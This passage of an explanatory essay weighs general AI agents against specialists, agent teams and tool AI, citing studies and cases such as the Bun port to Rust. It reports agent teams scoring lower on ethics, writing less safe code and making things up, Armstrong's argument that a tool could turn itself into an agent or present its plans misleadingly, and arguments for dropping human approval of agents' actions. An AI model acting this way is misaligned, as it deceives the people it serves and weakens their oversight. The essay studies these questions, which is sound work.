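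So breadth did reduce performance, but only slightly, and the specialists first needed a long period of shared general training. At the 1.3-billion-parameter size, specialists that skipped this training did much worse than the general model. Together, the 16 specialists also took up 16 times as much storage as one model of their size. Keeping only two of them for each test, chosen to suit it, lowered the score by about one percentage point, a large part of the original lead.

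Another of their experiments suggests why breadth can reduce performance. They had a tiny model memorise invented phone numbers from two directories. When the directories were identical, training on both together was always best. When the directories had no entries in common and training was limited, accuracy peaked with 20–40% of the training shared and then fell, because a single model didn't have room for both directories. A large model has more room, which fits the results for languages.

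Specialists can also contribute to a general model. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes four specialists that were trained separately and then merged by averaging their parameters. The merged model beat a generalist that had the same amount of training, especially in mathematics. But the generalist had spent less of its training on mathematics, so the comparison partly reflects how training was divided among subjects. The merged model was also a single broad model rather than an ensemble of specialists.

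Specialists are less useful without a router or merging. *KALAVAI* (2026) tracked small specialists in code, science and fiction and found that each one got steadily better at its own kind of text and steadily worse at the others.

### Mathematics, proteins and chess

Google DeepMind scored higher at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, after it switched from specialised systems to a general one. In 2024 it entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which were built for mathematics. Experts first had to translate the questions into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). In 2025 the company used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model that reasons at length, and scored 35 points, enough for gold (Google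 DeepMind, 2025).

General models have since become much better at mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that a specialist should keep its lead in a field where correctness is easy to define. Developers probably do train their general models heavily in mathematics, as Goldfeder and colleagues could reply, but that training evidently didn't require a separate model.

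Proteins are a less clear case. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general models can design new proteins, usually a job for specialised biology models, by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News (2026). However, specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. The result also doesn't show that a general model has caught up with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of existing proteins rather than designing new ones.

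Narrow programs are still the best at chess, and have been far stronger than the best human players for years. LeCun says that people play badly because they search too slowly and remember too little. A language model that works through moves in words has much the same handicap against a program that checks millions of positions a second. But a general agent can run a chess program as a software tool, so the customer can get the narrow program's stronger play while dealing only with the general agent.

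Narrow systems should last longest in work where the task never changes and speed matters more than understanding. They can also be small. In mid-2025, Eric Drexler noted that the strongest speech recognition models had at most about 2 billion parameters, and the strongest robot control models about 0.1 billion, while leading language models had hundreds of billions.

### How much do smaller models save?

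A specialised model that is slightly worse than a general one may still win if it is much cheaper. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) argues that the savings from using a smaller model are enormous, because training cost grows with the square of a model's size. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, and the most efficient number of tokens is itself proportional to the number of parameters. A model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the text and a tenth of the computing for each token, so it costs about a hundredth as much to train.

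By this calculation, the budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would cover 100 models with 50 billion, or 10,000 with 5 billion. The table also shows how much text the models would be trained on at about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio Seto and colleagues used as their standard.

| | One large model | 100 medium models | 10,000 small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in each | 500 billion | 50 billion | 5 billion |
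| Parameters in total | 500 billion | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Tokens for each | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| Tokens for all | 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

Drexler emphasises the second row. Together, the smaller models could hold 10 to 100 times as much information, and each would be 10 to 100 times cheaper to run. The last row shows a difficulty, because there aren't a trillion tokens of good text on cardiology, so most specialists would have to be trained on much of the same general material. Each would spend part of its training on grammar and common knowledge that a single large model learns only once. Seto and colleagues' best plan avoids this duplication because it uses almost half the budget for a shared phase.

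The square rule also depends on developers training each model for the most efficient length of time. Many train small models for much longer, because a small model trained on more text performs better and is still cheap to run. Seto and colleagues note that developers now often train models with fewer than 7 billion parameters on between 4 and 30 trillion tokens. If the medium models are trained on as much text as the large one, the same budget trains 10 of them instead of 100.

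Drexler acknowledges other costs. Someone has to decide where a specialist would be useful, collect its data and check its answers, and the people who know enough to do this mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering firms rather than AI companies. Coordinating the specialists also takes work. He expects AI to make both easier, and points out that fine-tuning a general model avoids part of the expense.

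The calculation doesn't measure how good the small models would be. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) gives some support to Drexler's side. It trained specialists in chemistry, physics and languages, used them to teach other models, and compared the results with larger general models of the same family. Specialist training consistently improved performance in the chosen field, and the paper concludes that it uses parameters more efficiently than making a general model bigger. Small specialists are therefore efficient for their size within one family of models, but beating the best general model on the market is a harder test.

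But a cheap model doesn't have to be a narrow one. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If an attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus, each success costs about $1.54 with Ergo and $11.76 with Opus. A buyer who can test the code automatically could try Ergo first and send only its failures to Opus. The average task would then cost $4.50 instead of $10, with at least as many successes as Opus alone. These savings come from differences in price and quality between two models that may be equally broad, so they aren't evidence for specialisation.

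The cost of wrong answers also matters. If a programmer's time to check and repair each failure costs $60, Ergo on its own costs an average of $22 a task and Opus $19. A small model, whether broad or narrow, is the better buy mainly where mistakes are cheap to catch.

### Specialists inside a general model

Developers can save money on a large general model by using only part of it at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If a model has 64 experts of equal size and uses four per token, it can store what all 64 have learned, but the experts do only a sixteenth of the computing they would do if all of them processed every token. Drexler notes that this lowers costs by a constant factor but doesn't change how they scale with size.

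The experts specialise to some extent, although nobody assigns them subjects in advance. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) examined models of up to 120 billion parameters and found that some experts corresponded to particular fields. Steering a model towards the experts for a chosen field improved its answers in that field without further training. Its answers in other fields also improved, so this specialisation didn't reduce the model's breadth.

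Goldfeder and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as evidence for their side, because these models achieve breadth through specialised parts. They also accept that a general system might match a protein specialist if it developed specialised parts of its own. Counting specialisation inside a model makes their claim much easier to defend but much less useful for predicting which products will win. Seto's 16 copies and a mixture-of-experts model both send work to specialised parameters. But the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are trained together and share the rest of the network, the model can switch between them from one word to the next, and the customer buys it all as one model. If that model reads scans as well as a hospital's specialised program does, the program's maker loses the sale, even though the model has specialised parts.

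## Does one general agent beat a team of specialised agents?

An aerospace company could ask one general agent to design a wing, or it could use separate AI services for aerodynamics, materials and testing. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that services like these could eventually supply everything people want from a general agent. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. The collection would have general intelligence without any single system needing to have it.

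The obvious difficulty for a team of specialised services is a task that none of them covers. Drexler answers that developing AI also consists of tasks, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building a system and testing it, and that AI services can gradually take these over. A customer with a new kind of task would ask for a new service, which existing services would build while others coordinated the work. On this view, the collection could grow to cover any task, so a general agent would offer nothing extra.

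Drexler's services could still use broad knowledge. A good translation service might draw on chemistry, history and psychology but do nothing except translate. Some services could also be agents, as long as their tasks had clear limits. He objected mainly to the single agent that does everything and keeps improving itself. He thought it more practical to keep development separate from use, so that developers could pool the experience of many copies, test an upgrade and release a stable version.

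Drexler's report came out in January 2019, just before foundation models changed how developers build AI. Critics later objected that it left readers imagining a separate model trained from scratch for each job. Most services now start from one of a few general models, which means that much of the generality is in the model rather than in the collection of services. New services can also appear much faster than the report suggested, because adapting an existing model takes little extra training. Narrow services may still make sense, since a small adapted model is cheaper to run than a large general one.

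Drexler has accepted much of this. He had expected specialised systems, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. But a general model also makes specialisation easier, because a developer can fit it to a narrow job with a prompt or a little training. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is worth more than an equally capable set of task-focused ones.

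### One agent and a team on the same budget

Experiments can test part of this claim, but nearly all of them assign different roles to copies of one general model. In the earlier example, specialists scored 1.0 on their own tasks and the generalist scored 0.7. Copies of one model have no such difference in skill, so any loss from coordination makes the team worse than a single agent unless dividing the work helps in some other way. For example, each agent might have less to read, or one agent might catch another's mistakes.

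Teams also tend to use more computing than the single agent they compete with, which can raise their scores whether or not the teamwork helps. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore gave both sides the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out its answer. The questions required several facts in combination, such as the birthplace of the director of a particular film. They tried five kinds of team:

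- a planner splits the question into steps, and workers pass their results along (sequence);
- workers solve separate parts at the same time (parallel);
- a fact extractor, a sceptic and two solvers each look at the whole question (roles);
- two agents answer and then criticise each other (debate);
- several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer (selection).

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

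| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequence | Parallel | Roles | Debate | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Most teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but that is too few for any useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent beat every kind of team. With 10,000, three kinds had almost caught up, though the single agent used fewer tokens. In one of the exceptions, on the harder questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. A single agent told to analyse the question before answering scored 45.5%.

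Tran and Kiela offer a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Call the correct answer Y, everything the single agent can see C, and the messages that team members pass on M. Since the messages are made from C, they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full material will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But real models can lose track of what matters, so a team may do better than a single agent.

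To test this, the two researchers damaged the text that one model received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the team that worked in sequence. At 70%, the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences hurt both but did not put the team ahead.

They also looked at the mistakes Gemini 2.5 Flash made on the harder questions. The single agent was right and the team wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. This helped when the single agent had stopped looking too soon, but more often the team drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, the team found the right answer but left it out of its final reply. None of these questions required software tools, so the results may not apply to agents that act on a computer.

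### Does discussion help?

A fairer comparison for a team of five agents is one model that answers the same question five times and takes a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine published studies covering 516 team set-ups and found that many of the reported gains disappear under this comparison. Of 123 cases in which a team beat a single quick answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated answers. In one of the studies, a vote on five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a debate among the five and 67.0% for a single answer.

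Discussion can lower accuracy because agents with the right answer sometimes change their minds. Suppose that in each round 20% of the agents that are wrong switch to the right answer, and 10% of those that are right switch to a wrong one. If a share p of agents is right at the start, the round changes that share by

0.2 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × p

which is positive only if p is below two thirds. A group that starts at 60% rises to 62%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. Better models therefore gain less from debate, unless they are also better at recognising which of them is right.

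Agents that all receive the same prompt can't give one another any information about the world beyond what the prompt contains. They have more to gain from talking when each holds a different part of the evidence, but they still have to share it and combine it correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debating agents with divided evidence, they did worse than random guessing among four choices.

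Extra computing doesn't always give a team an advantage either. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. The team did no better with the same amount of computing. With two to three times as much, it only matched the single agent, and both scored 73.9%.

### Which jobs suit a team?

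Whether one agent beats a team depends heavily on the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work that require an agent to act, observe the result and adjust. It compared one agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and an equal computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the software joined their results. The other three had an orchestrator, discussion among equals, or both.

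| Work | One agent | Best team | Teams compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 15% to 2% lower |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6% | 70% to 39% lower |

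Teams were on average 0.3% worse than single agents, but that figure combines a large gain in finance with a large loss in planning. In finance, one agent could study a company's regulatory filings while others looked at the news and the effects on its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent covered less of the same material. In the planning tasks, set in *Minecraft*, making a wall took three short steps: find the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used much of their budget on messages about a job that one of them could have finished alone.

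Coordination used more tokens per completed task, even where it helped. Per token, the single agent completed about three times as many tasks as the teams with either an orchestrator or discussion, and five times as many as the teams with both.

Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If it holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for more of today's work, and teams will be useful mainly on harder jobs. The rule's predictions were correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. But it doesn't fit the office tasks well, because the best team did slightly better there than a single agent that already scored 62.9%. A stricter statistical analysis had only six kinds of work to compare and couldn't confirm that teams help less as the single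 agent's score rises.

Some teams mixed strong and weak models. In web research, mixed teams with an orchestrator did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than the other way round. Jozefiak does the reverse, using a leading model to direct smaller ones, though this may still save money because the workers do most of the computing. Mixed teams with an orchestrator also scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. The models differed in general ability and had no separate specialties. Kim and colleagues leave teams of specially trained models to future research, so their results don't show whether Drexler's services would beat a general agent.

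Very long jobs may favour teams for another reason. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake at each step has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without one, and practically no chance of completing a million. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task with no errors by splitting it into single steps. Splitting could help because, in the paper's model, the chance of failing at a step depends on how much text the agent has to attend to and how much thinking it does. One agent on a long job accumulates text, whereas a fresh agent needs only the text for its own step. But each hand-off may leave out something that a later step needs. The *Minecraft* jobs were so short that one agent never had much to keep track of, so splitting them added hand-offs without reducing that load.

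### A market in which agents bid for work

Researchers designed the teams in these experiments, but in *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let a market form them. Each agent has a fixed bid and a prompt that tells it when to offer its services and what to do. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents that have offered acts, and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose a planner wins the first step with a bid of 2, and an executor wins the second with a bid of 5 and solves the task for a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, so it gains 3. The executor pays 5 and receives 10, so it gains 5. The planner profits because it left the task in a state that another agent was willing to pay for.

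Agents also pay rent. New agents with revised prompts replace those that go bankrupt, and the richest agents produce altered copies of themselves. This gives the system variation, retention and copying, the three conditions for selection.

The market outscored agents that had every tool on research questions about companies. Each agent in the market could use only one of four software tools, but after 30 training tasks the market scored 60%. A single agent with all four tools scored 45%, and a method that let fully equipped agents learn from shared experience scored 50%. The market also beat a single agent using the same model at designing computations for a specialised chip, by about 9% on a combined measure of energy and delay.

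On mathematics, the market averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent on the same model. The paper's headline comparison uses the market's best run, which scored 57.0%.

Most of the gains came from trying many prompts and keeping the good ones, rather than from the auction. On the company questions, the full system averaged 52.5% over repeated runs. The average was 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% when the richest agents no longer produced copies, and 26.0% when revised agents no longer replaced bankrupt ones. A developer could also select prompts this way for a single agent.

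Qi and colleagues then put a generalist with all the tools into the market for company questions, to see whether it would take over. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The specialists' prompts had become precise about when to use their one tool and what counted as good evidence, while the generalist's prompt had filled up with instructions for many situations.

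This is the most direct test so far of whether competition favours role-specialised agents over a general one, and the specialists won. But it was one experiment on one kind of work, and each step was sold separately, which suits agents that do a single step well. A customer who paid only for finished reports might have favoured the generalist. All the agents ran on the same unchanged model, so the market favoured division of labour but included no narrow models.

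### Do identical agents become specialists?

Competition can produce specialists even when competitors start out the same. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, had simple statistical programs forecast weather, traffic, prices and other quantities as conditions changed. In each round, only the program with the best forecast updated its record of which methods worked. Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for a program with no preference among conditions, to 1, for a program devoted to one. With four conditions, a program that gives 70% of its preference to one and 10% to each of the others scores 0.32. The programs scored above 0.30 on all six datasets, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline. With a bonus for doing well in their preferred condition, they averaged 0.75.

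The programs specialise largely because only winners learn. A program that wins on a few stormy days by luck gets better at forecasting on such days, while its rivals learn nothing from losing. Real companies, by contrast, can study a competitor's success. Each program also keeps a separate record for every condition, so a program with no rivals could have learned to handle them all. The experiment is good evidence that competition can divide a market among similar learners, but it doesn't show that a specialist forecasts better than a trained generalist would.

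Copies of a language model don't always spread out in this way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between two options. Agents running on the same model tended to make the same choice. Giving each agent a different number raised average completions from 6.00 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another, but giving all nine the same number didn't reliably help. With a third model, every agent chose the same option whatever the researchers did. A team of copies may therefore need some difference between its members before they can divide the work.

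### Who looks after the whole job?

A team can also be better than a single agent at its assigned work but act less ethically. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave single agents and teams 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs, such as helping a bank raise its profits from lending, modelled on cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. The team members had roles such as research director or cost analyst and emailed one another. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but scored 2.9 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

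Part of that gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. But the gap was still 2.3 points among proposals that attempted the job. A client who judged proposals only by their business value would have picked the team and unintentionally selected for lower ethical standards.

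The later experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, which found that teams wrote less safe programs for treating sepsis, help to explain such gaps. The researchers call the cause diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else. Across all the models, single agents' programs detected about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs did. The difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

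In a second task, a news recommendation system, teams recommended more misinformation than single agents did, by 12 to 17 percentage points with four of the models and 3 with the fifth. The same behaviours explained much less in this task, and diffusion of responsibility consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

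Two measures together made teams as safe as single agents. Written safety requirements seem to have made agents more cautious in writing their own parts, though they didn't make them test more often. The testing and fixing returned when one of the specialist coders also took on a generalist's job, taking charge of overall safety with the power to change any file.

All these teams had one owner and a shared goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user. The users had different goals but shared something, such as a calendar, a budget or a codebase. A single agent serving everyone produced better results for the group in every setting. When the separate agents couldn't communicate, their performance collapsed completely in two of the settings. Communication helped but did not close the gap. In the personal assistant setting,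 the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams. The separate agents undid one another's actions, made things up, and got stuck more often as the group grew.

These agents differed in whom they served, not in what they could do, so the result favours one agent over several but does not favour general agents over specialised ones. It also shows why competition may not produce the arrangement that works best for a group. People usually choose their own assistant, and each may prefer one that takes their side, even if they would all do better with a shared one.

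## Does autonomy give an AI system an advantage?

A travel assistant that waits for its user to click "buy" may be just as capable as one that buys the ticket itself, so competition could favour autonomy without favouring generality. Writers on AI safety have argued since 2012 about whether tools can compete with agents.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a charity that studied the dangers of future AI for assuming that a very capable AI would have to be an agent. He proposed building tools instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He argued that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve an aim, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, while an agent carries it out. Programmers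 can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected that even an AGI could run as a tool. People could then inspect its reasoning and decide what to do.

Some people objected that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. Its users could drop particular checks once experience showed this was safe. Others told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone who did this would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that security measures should be used to stop them. He argued that tools would be safer than agents and still extraordinarily useful, but not that they would beat agents in open competition.

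The charity's response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, classed such a tool as a kind of oracle, an AI that only answers questions, in this case with a plan. A person who reads the plan may still miss its flaws. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, has pointed out that a summary of the plan might omit a drawback people would care about, or show the plan in the most attractive light.

### How much does approval slow an agent down?

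Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would win because they act faster and learn better. His argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If human supervisors account for half the time a trading firm takes over each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed, a limit that a rival without supervisors doesn't face.

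Suppose an agent takes 2 seconds for each action and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it. Each action then takes 32 seconds instead of 2, so approval makes the work 16 times slower. If a better model needs only half a second, approval makes it 61 times slower. Better models therefore increase the temptation to drop the check. But a person who approves less often can save most of the time:

| What the person approves | Time for 1,000 actions | Compared with no approval |
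|---|---|---|
| Every action | 8 hours 53 minutes | 16 times |
| Each batch of ten actions | 1 hour 23 minutes | 2.5 times |
| Only irreversible actions (0.8%) | 37 minutes | 1.1 times |
| Nothing | 33 minutes | 1 |

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents running on Anthropic's models appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Limiting approval to these actions works only if something reliably identifies them in advance.

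Whether approval is worth having also depends on what it prevents. It pays when

h × c × L > k

where h is the chance that an action is harmful, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss it would cause and k is the cost of approval. If h is 0.1%, c is 50% and L is $10,000, approval saves an average of $5 an action. A reviewer paid $60 an hour costs 50 cents for 30 seconds, so the check is well worth having. If the loss would be only $100, approval saves 5 cents and isn't worth it. With this reviewer, the break-even loss is $1,000. A trading firm would also have to count the profits it missed during those 30 seconds, while someone filing a tax return could ignore the delay.

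Reviewers also get tired. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. Most of the requests may well be harmless, but if fatigue cuts the chance of catching a harmful action from 50% to 5%, the break-even loss rises from $1,000 to $10,000.

A human reviewer can even make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of a form of chess in which each player uses a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, the programs had become so good that games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

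Trading firms largely stopped approving individual orders long ago. In 2012 a faulty program lost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and a rival took the firm over the following year. The industry still kept trading automatically, relying on automatic limits to block bad orders, because a firm that waited for human approval would be too late for most of its trades.

### Do agents learn better than tools?

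Gwern also argues that an agent can always confine itself to giving advice, so the best agent should at least match the best tool. This argument depends on the agent having learned when not to act, and it doesn't account for the damage the agent does while learning.

His stronger point is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a new material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Each test shows only whether the material melts at one temperature. If the system tests random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand tests. If it chooses the temperatures itself, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs only ten tests.

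Gwern finds the same advantage at several levels. A program that chooses its own computations can spend longer on the difficult parts of a problem. One that chooses its data can ask for the examples it would learn most from. One that experiments can discover things nobody has recorded. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then surpassed every human player by playing against itself. Gwern admits that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computing to train.

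Later progress has mostly supported him. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward for success. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times a program that trains a small AI model, trying to make the program faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

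In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents designed all their experiments and closed 97%, but they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

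Tools can have much of this advantage too. A developer can let a model learn by trial and error inside a closed computer system and then sell it as an adviser. A chatbot that reasons at length before answering roughly fits this description. It has learned partly through reinforcement and decides how much computing to use on a question, but its user still takes any action. Gwern's argument about learning supports autonomy in everyday use only where the work consists of many experiments, or where a system must act in the world to get the data it needs.

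### Would a tool turn itself into an agent?

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong gives a different reason to doubt that tools would remain tools. He imagines someone asking a very capable tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI itself is one of those resources, and may be the most useful. For many goals, the best plan would therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this only as a side effect. It might also lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so closely, that it effectively became an agent.

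Some readers replied that a tool with a limited request has no use for a permanent agent. Google Maps, for example, gives only the route the user asked for. But a tool that suggests one plan and then stops could still suggest a plan that creates an agent. Another reader suggested that people might gradually make a tool more like an agent because each change seemed like a good idea at the time.

Early chatbots wrote short pieces of code, which programmers copied into their own files. Developers then let the models edit the files, run the code and finally hand work to other agents. No tool had to manipulate people into this, because they could see that copying and pasting was the slow step.

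*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It also argues that training models to be more effective makes them more like agents, because harder tasks require more initiative. Gwern similarly points out that GPT-3 could imitate agents convincingly, although it had learned only by predicting text. If they are right, developers can't ensure that a model will be a tool just by not giving it a goal. A capable model stays a tool largely because of the software around it, which controls what it can access and who has to approve its actions.

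### How much autonomy do users allow?

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. The median was about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months, but the longest stretches grew quickly. The longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. This increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users were learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

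New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. That would be sensible, since approving each action takes time, but the figures don't prove that people watch closely. Longer turns give users more time to interrupt, and people who had bad experiences with the agent may have given up before their 750th session.

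Users tend to keep control over what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about 12 for people who knew the subject well and five for novices. So people can direct an agent's goals more closely while giving it more autonomy in how it carries out the job.

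Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models also keep people involved. About 73% of the agents' actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. These estimates come from an AI model's reading of the records, cover only Anthropic's models, and leave out any later checks. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can usually test a change and undo it. A bank or a hospital might allow agents much less autonomy.

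### What has autonomy achieved?

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used a new Claude model to translate its 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust. Faults in how Bun handled memory had kept causing crashes, and Rust prevents many such faults. Sumner was the only engineer directing the work, which would normally have taken a small team a year.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ported Bun to Rust. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then divided 1,448 files among 64 agents. Within minutes they were undoing one another's work, so he changed the rules and started again. The agents then translated everything in about two days, with two AI reviews of each change. Working unsupervised from midnight until late morning,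 they fixed about 16,000 errors, and they continued until the program passed its tests. The port took 11 days and would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and he would never have asked them to do it.

Requiring a person to approve every change would have removed most of that advantage. A careful programmer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 33 working weeks to read the finished code once. Bun's large automated test suite did most of the checking instead, and few organisations have comparable tests for contracts or medical decisions. The port is also evidence only for autonomy, not for general agents over specialists, because it was one narrow kind of work shared among 64 copies of a model.

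Users had to wait much longer than the 11 days. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out in late July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release. Unfinished proposals from its AI programmer had almost doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. Willison (2026) reported that a stable version came out on 26 August, with many other new features and more than 2,900 fixes. That was about 15 weeks after the agents finished the port. Some of the delay must have been due to the extra features, but Amdahl's law would also predict a delay if the agents had sped up only the writing. There is also a conflict of interest, since Bun (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought the company in December 2025 and that Sumner works there.

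*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes another case like Bun's, in which a port that GitHub could not have afforded before agents produced 800,000 lines of working Rust.

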